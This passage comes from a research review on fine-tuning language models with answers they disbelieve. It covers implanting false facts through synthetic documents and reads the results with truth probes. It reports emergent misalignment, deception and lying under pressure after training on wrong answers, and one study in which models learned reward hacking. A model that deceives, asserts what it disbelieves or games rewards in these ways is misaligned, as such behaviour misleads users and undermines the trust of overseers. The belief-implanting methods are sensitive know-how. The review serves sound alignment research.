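When the model and the training answer conflict over a fact, the method of Diao and colleagues, like that of Wu and colleagues, mostly leaves the model's mistake in place. The loss on low-entropy tokens fell towards zero during ordinary fine-tuning but hardly moved with the entropy weight. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can preserve confident errors and is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts.

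### The moment the preference flips

If training keeps pushing against a confident answer, the model's preference can switch quite suddenly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, observed this with false facts. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known subjects. Each appeared in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts, and the researchers varied the share of statements that gave a wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They measured belief as a difference in log-probability:

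ΔLL = ln P(true answer | question) − ln P(false answer | question)

A negative value means the model prefers the false answer. The models preferred the false answer on 5–9% of questions when 10% of the statements were false, on 27–33% when half were false, and on more than 55% when at least 90% were false. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models mostly switched from one answer to the other without an unclear stage in between. For a given question, the preference typically held steady for a long time and then flipped between one checkpoint and the next. When all the statements were false, the first clear shift came after only about 1,000 training steps.

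Churina and colleagues also examined where in the network the change appeared. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer ranks highest there. In a 36-layer model, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly from layer 25 onwards. This might suggest that retraining changed the layers near the output and left the old belief intact in earlier ones, although answers are often hard to read in earlier layers anyway. Copying activations from the original model into the retrained one restored up to 56.8% of the lost answers, but this doesn't show that the retrained model still had the knowledge, because the copied activations brought it from the original model.

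The false statements affected more than the trained sentences. The models' commonsense reasoning got worse, and some of the false preferences carried over into other languages.

### Probes before and after training on true verdicts

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives the clearest sign that training on true labels can change a belief. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong. A model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, for example, but give a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer to see whether it would take the answer back. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to questions like this one and 15% of its wrong answers about celebrities' children, and two other models did worse.

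Yang and Jia found a possible reason using a truth probe they had fitted on unrelated trivia. Just after the model gave a wrong answer, the probe often scored that answer as correct, and the score was a better predictor of whether the model would retract the answer than of whether the answer was right. When they pushed the activations towards "incorrect", models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, and pushing the other way almost eliminated retractions. The models therefore use the state that the probe measures, as Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

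Yang and Jia next fine-tuned the models to write "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. Llama's retraction rate for wrong answers rose to 85% and 90% on the two sets of questions. The original probe, which they did not refit, also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after fine-tuning. They conclude that the training made the model's beliefs about its answers more accurate rather than just teaching it a phrase.

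This supports the hypothesis that the belief changes along with the answer, but it was an easy case because the model already knew where Clinton was born and only failed to use that knowledge while answering. The case is closer to the Volvo Buses example, where a probe favoured the correct answer all along, than to a model that, by every measure, believes the answer is Sydney.

The probe may also have scored better after fine-tuning because it detected the verdict the model was about to write. It reads the activations at the end of the answer, just before a verdict such as "is not the correct answer", and the trained verdicts always matched the truth. Yang and Jia did not test this explanation by training a second copy of the model on false verdicts.

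### Prompts, edits and documents

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of ways to change what a model believes. They used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. The most plausible were events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Then came false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and egregious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

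- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective.
- Editing: a method called AlphaEdit altered the weights so that a given subject led to a new answer, for example changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning: a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted. The researchers trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages, with the same objective as in pretraining.

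They then tested the model on related tasks, challenged it, and probed its activations. For the cake fact, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

| Method | Related tasks | Under challenge | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model usually applied the fact | It often gave the fact up | A standard truth probe read most of the facts as true, but a stricter probe could tell them from real ones |
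| Editing | The model rarely applied the fact | It gave the fact up | Poor results here as well |
| Documents | The model usually applied the fact, except for some egregious ones | It usually kept the fact, again with egregious exceptions | The standard probe read most of the facts as true, and the stricter probe missed the most plausible ones |

In one challenge, the instructions told the document-trained model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. This lowered its belief only slightly. In another, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns, and the document-trained model often defended it with details from its training documents. Letting a document-trained model reason for longer before answering made no consistent difference.

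Training on documents probably changes a model's beliefs more deeply than editing does because the model has to learn more than a single answer. An edit attaches a new answer to one subject. Slocum and colleagues had to break a complicated fact into many single statements to edit it into a model, and the edited model often learned one aspect or consequence without the rest. The documents present the fact in many settings, along with reasons for it and its consequences. A model that had memorised only the sentence "cakes bake at 450°F" would predict much of this text badly, so training favours learning the fact more broadly.

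Even then, the model may not fully believe what it was taught. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues trained the stricter probes on many facts at once, including 20 false and 20 true facts that they had implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, to look for any single direction that separated false from true. These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events after the training cut-off and three of the five from before it. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they picked out, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have detected traces of that. The true facts were implanted to check for such traces, not to test whether training can correct a model's mistakes.

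A model may also absorb a fact from documents without acting on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

### Neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted on an AI safety forum, tested whether implanting a belief also changes the beliefs that depend on it. It trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents to implant three false facts, and applied truth probes to the models. For each fact, it used 20 statements that would be more likely if the fact were true.

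In the smaller model, the probe's score for the claim about how to bake cakes rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average score for related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the claim's score rose from 0.09 to 0.47, so the probe still rated it slightly more likely false than true, and the score for related statements barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.45. The larger model changed more on the claim that the results of calculations depend on where you are. The score for that claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and the score for related statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60. The smaller model's scores also changed for unrelated statements that should have stayed the same, so broader change is not always a good sign.

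The study also measured how well the models still separated 40 plain truths and falsehoods, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". These are the results for the larger model:

| Training data | Average score of true statements | Average score of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False: baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| False: a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| False: calculations depend on location | 0.70 | 0.03 |
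| Neutral: conversations about booking flights | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Truthful: conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The study attributes the loss of separation to false facts, and refitting the probe after training did not remove the loss. But training on ordinary maths problems had nearly the same effect, so some of the loss may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text. Correct labels should do less harm than false ones if falsehood is the cause, even when the model disbelieves them, but they could do just as much if the cause is unfamiliarity.

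### Warnings that the training overrides

These documents presented false claims as true. Training on documents that correctly call a claim false can also implant the claim, an effect called negation neglect. One experiment used six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B treated the claims as true in 2.5% of its answers. This rose to 88.6% after training on documents that opened and closed with warnings that the story was made up, and to 92.4% after training on documents without the warnings. When the model read the documents with warnings in its prompt instead of training on them, it mostly rejected the claims.

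Adding the correct story, including the real winner's name, still left the rate at about 40%. The denial worked only when it was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". Two claims worded this way had rates of 0% and 7%. A training answer that repeats a common mistake and then calls it a myth might therefore strengthen the mistake.

These experiments also provide evidence on whether a model can believe one thing and answer another. Extra training examples that deny the claim in conversation can stop a model from asserting it, even while the model learns to predict the documents well. If training on the documents then continues without those examples, the model soon asserts the claim again. At least for these facts, gradient descent seems more likely to produce a model that treats the claim as true everywhere than one that keeps a separate answer for conversations.

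### Believing whatever the prompt contains

A model can also learn to adopt false facts in general. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a method that puts a false fact between special tags at the start of each synthetic document and trains the model to predict the rest. After training on documents about many false facts, the model is given a new one in the same tags. For example, it might be told that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and then asked to plan a trip to Canada's capital.

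The study's "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model's responses often acted on the fact too, but they nearly always mentioned that it came from the prompt. When a user pushed back twice, the trained model gave up the fact more often than models each trained on documents about that one fact.

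To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. When the trained model processed a false fact, they appeared no more often than for a true one. This makes it less likely that the trained model was only acting as if it believed the fact. It still doesn't count as a belief in this report, where a belief has to hold across contexts, because the researchers chose the training settings so that the model would believe the fact only when the tags contained it.

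The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tags, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose on several tests, but the researchers point out that this reward could teach a model to stop mentioning the tags without believing the fact any more than before.

### When belief follows the answer

Variety in the training text seems to matter most. In an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, which models answered with the false fact either way, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on questions about the fact's consequences. Training a model on many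 rewordings of the same question about Australia's capital could therefore teach it to say "Canberra" very reliably without teaching it that the parliament is there.

How well training implants a false fact also depends on which parts of the text the loss covers. Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the model's replies. Slocum and colleagues found that training this way on synthetic conversations implanted false facts less effectively than training on documents. When they included the user's messages in the loss, conversations worked as well as documents, perhaps because those messages often presuppose the fact.

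Models usually came to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and egregious facts needed more. The documents had to agree with each other and state the fact clearly, but citing real experts and institutions made no difference. Consistency also seemed to matter in the experiments by Churina and colleagues, where the false answer won far less often when half of the statements contradicted it.

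The last condition is that the model does not find the new answer too implausible. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the facts. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale of one to ten, predicted the outcome less well.

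None of these conditions requires the fact to be true. A correct label that a model considers absurd could be as hard to implant as an absurd falsehood. Truth should still help indirectly, because real documents supporting a true fact already exist. Continued pretraining on such documents reduced the conflicts in the experiments by Xue and colleagues.

A single fine-tuning example with the label "Canberra" meets few of these conditions. It has one wording, a loss on one or two tokens, and no text about what follows from the answer. It is therefore more likely to change the model's reply without changing its belief than the experiments with documents suggest. The experiments above don't show how much more likely, because none of them trained a model on short, true answers that contradicted its confident beliefs and then checked those beliefs with indirect questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues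 used a truth probe on models fine-tuned on false answers and found that belief in the old fact survived to very different degrees.

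## Experiments on whether asserting disbelieved answers spreads to other behaviour

Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect that if a model learns to say "Canberra" but still believes the answer is Sydney, the mismatch will spread beyond that question. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow data unrelated to it. Researchers first saw it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they fine-tuned it only on insecure code, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Training on wrong advice has a similar effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before training and more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

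Wrong advice can hurt someone who follows it, so these experiments don't show whether the harm or the falsehood causes the change in other behaviour. To isolate the falsehood, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers with no harmful content and measured how strongly the models disbelieved them. This is the closest large experiment to the Canberra case, but it differs because its labels were false.

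### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used four kinds of question: arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They instructed a model to answer each question incorrectly, then asked it three times to rewrite its answer to be even more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the versions into five training sets of 1,672 questions each. A sixth set contained correct answers. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

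These examples come from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Level | A maths problem whose answer is 108 | "Where would you go to see the Eiffel Tower?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct working, but the last line gives 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | Misreads one quantity and gets 324 | London |
| 5 | Gets several steps wrong and ends with 240 | It is floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

To measure belief, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions held out from training. Each question offered the true answer and one wrong answer from each of five levels of wrongness. They rotated the options through every position and averaged the results. Before training, the model gave less probability to answers that were more wrong, and a truth probe ranked the answers in the same order.

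They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set and asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training. The share of misaligned responses was 4% after training on the least wrong maths answers and more than 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The model's general knowledge and ability to follow instructions barely changed, apart from modest losses in a few trivia and cooking sets.

In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlation between disbelief and misalignment was above 0.8 on the questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute. Each correlation comes from only about five training sets. With five points, a correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the result from any single subject is weak evidence.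 The same pattern in all four subjects is stronger evidence. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B.

### What else rises with wrongness

From level 1 to level 5, the answers become more absurd as well as harder to believe. Someone who says that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid could be confused, but someone who says that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or trying to annoy. A model trained on 1,672 absurd answers may be learning to imitate a person who does that, and its disbelief may matter only because it shows what sort of person is talking. An experiment could separate the effects of disbelief and absurdity by training on answers that a model disbelieves equally but that differ in absurdity. The Madrid and Gulf of Mexico answers might be such a pair, since a competent model should be almost certain that both are wrong.

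The way the researchers produced the answers also changes with the level. They told the model to give wrong answers confidently and never hint that anything was wrong, and they repeated these instructions for each rewrite. The most wrong answers probably went through more rewrites. The training data doesn't include the instructions, but the answers might still carry traces of them.

The measurements after training are hard to interpret too. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found three things:

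- When the model answered freely, its answers were about as wrong as the ones it had been trained on.
- In multiple-choice questions, it still preferred the true answer.
- The truth probe had more trouble telling the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth, and the trouble grew with the level of wrongness.

They call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. But the multiple-choice result suggests that the model kept its old beliefs, while the probe result suggests that it was giving them up. The probe might also have picked up which answer the training prescribed, as can happen with any probe used after fine-tuning.

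A probe that works well on a model might work poorly if the model later becomes badly misaligned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared probes fitted before and after training that made Llama 3.3 70B emergently misaligned. The direction that separated true statements from false ones changed a lot. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58, where 1 would mean no change, compared with about 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning to play historical figures.

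### One false fact at a time

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested a more realistic case than fine-tuning a model on answers that put the Eiffel Tower in the sea. They changed one fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model. They began with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the original model clearly held the true version, including the result of the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership and the legalisation of cannabis in Germany.

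For each fact they wrote 120 questions that didn't presuppose either version. Some asked about the fact directly. Others only depended on it, such as a request from a Londoner to plan a weekend in Paris, including anything to sort out before travelling. They then produced three sets of answers:

- True: the answers rest on what actually happened.
- Instructed-false: the model that wrote the answers had instructions to answer questions on this subject incorrectly, on the basis of a given false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false.
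- Immersive-false: the instructions described a world in which the same false claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

Again they deleted the instructions before training. Afterwards they measured how much of the old belief remained with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

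A positive value means that the probe still rates the true version higher. Zero means it rates the two versions equally, and a negative value means it rates the false version higher.

Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers as often as before training. All the models trained on instructed-false answers asserted the false fact, but some became much more misaligned than others. Misalignment correlated closely with the surviving belief, at 0.96 on the standard questions and 0.77 on the second set. These figures are uncertain because there were so few facts, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. One fact, about Pluto, caused more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict.

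The immersive answers caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on the standard questions and for 11 on the second set, where the two versions of a fact about mitochondria caused equal misalignment. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the world's largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some facts about people and events in the news. Most models trained on immersive answers ended with a surviving belief below zero, so according to the probe they had come to believe the false version.

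This is the best evidence that it matters whether a model comes to believe the answers it learns to give. Models that do seem to behave better elsewhere than models that give the same answers without believing them. However, the probe results are hard to reconcile with those from the first experiment. The most misaligned models in that experiment were the ones in which the probe had most trouble telling true answers from false, whereas in this one they were those in which the probe still separated them clearly. The two experiments agree only if belief is measured by the multiple-choice probabilities in the first and by the probe score in the second.

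Surviving belief, as measured by the probe, doesn't explain the whole difference between the two framings either. At the same level of surviving belief, the immersive models were still less misaligned than the instructed ones. Something else about the instructed answers must have mattered, and the orders to give them are an obvious candidate.

### Traces of an order to deceive

A model fine-tuned on text it wrote under an instruction can learn to behave as though the instruction were still there. Here the instruction was to answer incorrectly and hide that the answer was wrong, so the training answers might have taught the model to deceive, whether or not it disbelieved the particular fact.

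Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found differences between the two false versions. A simple classifier that counted words could tell instructed answers from immersive ones 89% of the time, or 72% using only function words such as "the" and "of". But when they trained it on six facts and tested it on a seventh, its accuracy was 60%, not far above chance, so most of what it had learned was tied to particular subjects. They also measured eight personality traits in the text, using directions in the original model's activations. The instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts they examined, and higher on dishonesty for four. The researchers acknowledge that the sycophancy score may reflect their own instructions, which asked for a compliant stance.

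Two ordinary screening methods, a safety classifier and a GPT-4o judge, each flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any of the false-fact sets, compared with 76–99% in sets of bad medical and financial advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence against the traces as a general explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they considered whether earlier experiments had merely transferred misalignment from the prompt into the model through the text. To test this, they used reinforcement learning, which gives the model no text to imitate. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers on health, law, car maintenance and code, and it became misaligned in many of these subjects. The model gave these answers without being ordered to deceive, so emergent misalignment doesn't require such an order. But wrong answers in these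 subjects can do harm, and the result might not hold for harmless facts.

An experiment on harmless facts could avoid the problem by collecting false answers from a model that believed them, then training a better-informed model on those answers. The second model would disbelieve them, but nobody would have written them to deceive.

### Subtle and obvious mistakes

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than fine-tuning it on obviously wrong ones. If disbelief drove the misalignment, the obvious mistakes should have caused more. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, personal finance and maths, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. The obvious mistakes were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtle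 ones contained more technical detail. Both kinds of wrong answer caused a lot of misalignment, and the correct answers caused none.

This weakens the case that misalignment rises steadily with disbelief but doesn't refute it. Wang and colleagues did not measure what GPT-4o believed. GPT-4o had written both kinds of mistake on request, so it may have disbelieved both almost completely. Their scoring also treated absurd or satirical responses as incoherent and replaced them with new samples. Models trained on obvious mistakes produced more of these responses, so the scoring may have hidden some of the effect of training on obvious mistakes. Subtly wrong medical advice is also worse in one respect than obviously wrong advice, because a patient might act on it.

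A third comparison gives mixed results. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong answers, then measured how often it deceived on DeceptionBench, which counts a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts that belief. The original model's deception rate was 26.9%.

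| Training subject | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Deception rose with severity in maths and medicine but not in code. The percentages are based on fewer than 200 test questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the model adopts a character. They broke GPT-4o's activations down into many features and looked for those that had become more active after training on wrong answers. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Some of the reasoning models trained on wrong answers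 also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

On this account, training on false answers makes a model more like the kind of character who would give them, such as a liar, a saboteur or a clown. Disbelief would matter only as evidence of who is speaking, since a model that thought the answers were right would have no reason to connect them with such a character. The contradiction between belief and statement would do no damage by itself. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives a reason why training might favour a change of character. Models can learn to give bad answers only in the subject they are trained on, but learning to behave badly across subjects is a more stable and efficient solution.

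The two explanations predict different results from role-play training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of several historical figures, who assert, for example, that the luminiferous aether exists. Truth-probe scores for these false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended the beliefs only 14% of the time. It had learned to say things it didn't believe, which should have made it broadly misaligned if inconsistency is the cause. If character is the cause, the model should behave about as well as the figure it plays, such as Darwin.

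The same researchers found that an emergently misaligned version of the model defended false statements 56% of the time, and that probe scores for falsehoods denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. This model seems to have partly believed what it was saying, rather than having only learned to contradict its beliefs.

### Misaligned answers and dishonest ones

In most of these experiments, a judge looks for malicious or harmful answers to standard questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. This doesn't measure dishonesty directly. A model could easily pass despite having picked up the habit of asserting things it disbelieves, and it would fail if it sincerely said it wanted to rule the world.

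Wrong maths shows how far the two can come apart. Mishra, Arulvanan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment from Narrow Finetuning*, compared 11 subjects and found no misaligned answers after training on wrong maths, against 88% after training on trivia about gory films. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad answers. After wrong maths, the average rate of misaligned answers to eight standard questions was again zero. But they also tested whether models would lie under pressure, mostly with questions from MASK, and here the same training had a clear effect. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

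Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For wrong maths, the change in deception was 0.31, which would take a model from lying 54% of the time to about 68%. Deception rose more than any other bad behaviour in nine of the 13 sets, and of all the bad behaviours, it was the one the standard questions predicted least well. Domingues and colleagues score answers against the facts without first establishing what each model believes, so some of these lies could be mistakes. But they found only a weak link between deception and loss of ability.

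Hu and colleagues used MASK's honesty score, which takes the model's beliefs into account. On one part of the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3 after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. On another part, which asks for disinformation, training on wrong maths had the opposite effect.

These results bear more directly on the question than the 60% figure does. In most of these tests, a model trained to give false answers in maths became more willing to say other things it didn't believe. The rate of openly malicious answers seems to depend much more on the training setup and the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used five times the learning rate of Domingues and colleagues, and they trained each model on its own wrong answers. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same family and size as the one that reached 60%, hardly changed after any of the 13 kinds of training.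 Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method could not reach enough of the model's unusual architecture.

The standard questions for measuring emergent misalignment are disputed. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening them changed the measured misalignment substantially. The forum post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* challenges whether many of the responses that the usual procedure counted as misaligned were misaligned.

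### Wrong guesses about bloggers

One group of researchers tested for the same kind of spread using much less blatant falsehoods and found almost none. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen2.5 32B and asked it to work out whether each author was male or female, cite its evidence and commit to an answer. It got 284 right and 116 wrong. The wrong answers were failed attempts to answer correctly, not responses to an instruction to deceive.

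They made training sets from these responses in two ways. One was to separate the right responses from the wrong ones. The other was to take only the right responses and create a false version by switching the final answer without changing the reasoning. In a typical altered response, the reasoning was that the tone slightly favoured a female author, but the final answer was that the author was male.

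The tests after training covered subjects far removed from blogging. The main test had 90 questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, which Qwen models often evade or answer with the official line. Training changed the model's answers, and in four of the trained versions the use of official framing fell by about 14 percentage points. But the models trained on false answers used official framing and evaded questions as often as those trained on true ones, so the change came from the training in general. Gemma 3 27B behaved in the same way, and two kinds of training based on rewards or preferences made no real difference.

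The model may not have known that its wrong answers were wrong, so the researchers sampled 16 responses per post and found 34 false ones that argued their case persuasively. A probe on the model's activations, read before it began to reason, recovered the actual gender of the post's author for 74% of them. Training on these responses moved the model towards the official line on the Chinese questions, which no other set had done. The effect was small, and the model's honesty under pressure on MASK did not change.

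The 74% is weaker evidence of disbelief than it sounds. Guessing would score 50%, and with 34 responses the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 85%. The probe was also trained on posts labelled with their authors' gender, so it could be extracting information that the model contains but doesn't use.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | The blog-post experiment |
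|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen2.5 32B |
| False answers | Written to order, with no hint of error | The model's own mistakes, or its correct reasoning with the answer switched |
| Size | 1,672 questions at each level of wrongness, or 120 questions about one fact | At most a few hundred responses, and 34 in the most demanding test |
| Evidence of disbelief | The model favours the true answer on multiple-choice questions and a truth probe | A probe finds the right gender for 74% of the 34 |
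| Main outcome | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions | Evasion and official framing on censored topics, and lying under pressure |
| Result | Misalignment rises with disbelief, to over 60% in maths | True and false answers have nearly the same effect |

The strength of the disbelief could explain much of the difference. A model can be nearly certain that the UK left the EU, but it can hardly be certain of a stranger's gender from one blog post. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found little misalignment after training on mildly wrong maths, and a wrong guess about a blogger is probably closer to the mild end of their scale, so the two studies may not conflict.

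A wrong guess is also weak evidence about the character of whoever makes it. Honest people often misjudge strangers, but they don't say that the UK is still in the EU when they know it left. The character explanation therefore predicts both results just as well as the disbelief explanation.

The outcome measures may explain some of the rest. According to *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, misalignment appears more readily when the test questions are structured like the training questions and leave room for a coherent harmful answer. Open-ended chat questions are more like short factual questions than like long blog posts with instructions for analysing them. It may also be that 34 examples are too few for any effect to show.

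The blog-post researchers also tried telling the model that it knew the author's gender and had to mislead people about it. This had no consistent effect, whereas instructions to deceive were associated with more misalignment in the single-fact experiment. If the instruction stayed in the training prompts, the lack of a consistent effect could be because the model learned to deceive when instructed to. Without the instruction in the prompts, it would have to learn some other way of producing the deceptive answers.

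A combined experiment could settle most of this. It would use facts the model is sure of, false answers that come from honest mistakes, the same number of examples at each level of disbelief, and both kinds of outcome measure.

### From false labels to true ones

All the disbelieved labels in these experiments were false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues still warn developers who update models with new facts, because a model also disbelieves facts that contradict what it has learned.

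The argument is sound for a single label taken alone. Suppose the model gives Canberra and Melbourne a 5% probability each of being the capital of Australia. Training on either label starts from the same loss and pushes down the probability of Sydney equally hard. Any difference between the effects of the two labels must come from how each relates to the other labels and to everything else the model has learned.

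Those relations could matter a great deal, because true labels fit together. A model can accept "Canberra", "Ankara" and "Brasília" as capitals by learning that many countries do not govern from their largest city. False answers that someone invents one at a time share no such explanation, except that their author is unreliable. True labels also tend to agree with more of what the model already knows.

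The immersive answers come closest to testing this reply. They embedded a claim in a coherent story, and the models believed the claim more and misbehaved less. Since the claim was false, the benefit came from the story's coherence rather than from truth. A true label without a story might not have the same benefit. The immersive instructions also told the model that it knew the claim to be true, which could have changed the answers' tone as well as their content.

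Another reply is that some labels only look disbelieved, because the model may recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. This doesn't apply to a firm misconception, where the model prefers the wrong answer however one asks. The true but disbelieved admissions in *Spilling the Beans* suggest that the truth of a label may not be enough to remove the worry either.

The proportion of disbelieved labels may matter more than either reply. In the experiments with false labels, every answer in a training set could be wrong, whereas the model already believes most of the answers in an ordinary correct set. In the sets that Xue and colleagues examined, 9–15% of labels conflicted with a confident belief of the model's. To the model, such a set looks like the work of a well-informed person who is usually right and occasionally surprising, while a set with only wrong answers looks like the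 work of someone dishonest or ignorant.

The comparison groups in these studies give this some support. Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same questions for 12 of their 13 sets. The average change in bad behaviour was −0.02, and the change in deception was −0.11. Wang and colleagues also found no misalignment after training on correct answers. If those sets contained a normal share of answers the model disbelieved, there were too few to do visible harm. But neither group separated the correct answers the model believed from those it disbelieved, so a small effect from the disbelieved ones could have been diluted by the rest.

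Even a small share of harmful answers in the training data can make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data and found that 1% was enough to lower Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by a quarter compared with the original model. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 8%.

No published experiment seems to train a model only on true answers it confidently disbelieves and then examine its behaviour on other subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues nearly had the material for one. They discarded 8 of their 20 facts because the original model didn't hold the true version. All 8 were events that happened after its training data ended, and for some of them the model may have favoured the false version. An election would work if the model is sure that the previous office-holder is still in power, because the winner's name would then be a correct label that it disbelieves.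 A matching training set could name the loser, as long as the model had considered both names equally unlikely.

If contradicting the model's beliefs causes the damage, both sets should make the model worse by about the same amount. If the damage depends on whether the answers fit together, the winners' names should do less harm, as long as the set includes enough about what the winners did next. Recent events might make the test too easy, because models accept plausible news more readily than they give up old beliefs. Popular misconceptions that a model has absorbed from its training text would be a harder test and closer to the Canberra case, but it may be difficult to find enough of them in the best current models.

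## Experiments that train models to be honest

If training on false answers in one subject can make a model behave worse in others, training on honest answers might have the opposite effect. Since 2025, several groups have fine-tuned models on narrow examples of honesty, mostly admissions of mistakes, and tested whether the models then become more open about other things. In nearly all the training text from these experiments, the model believes what is true and disbelieves what is false, but one experiment used true statements that the model disbelieved.

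### Admitting wrong answers

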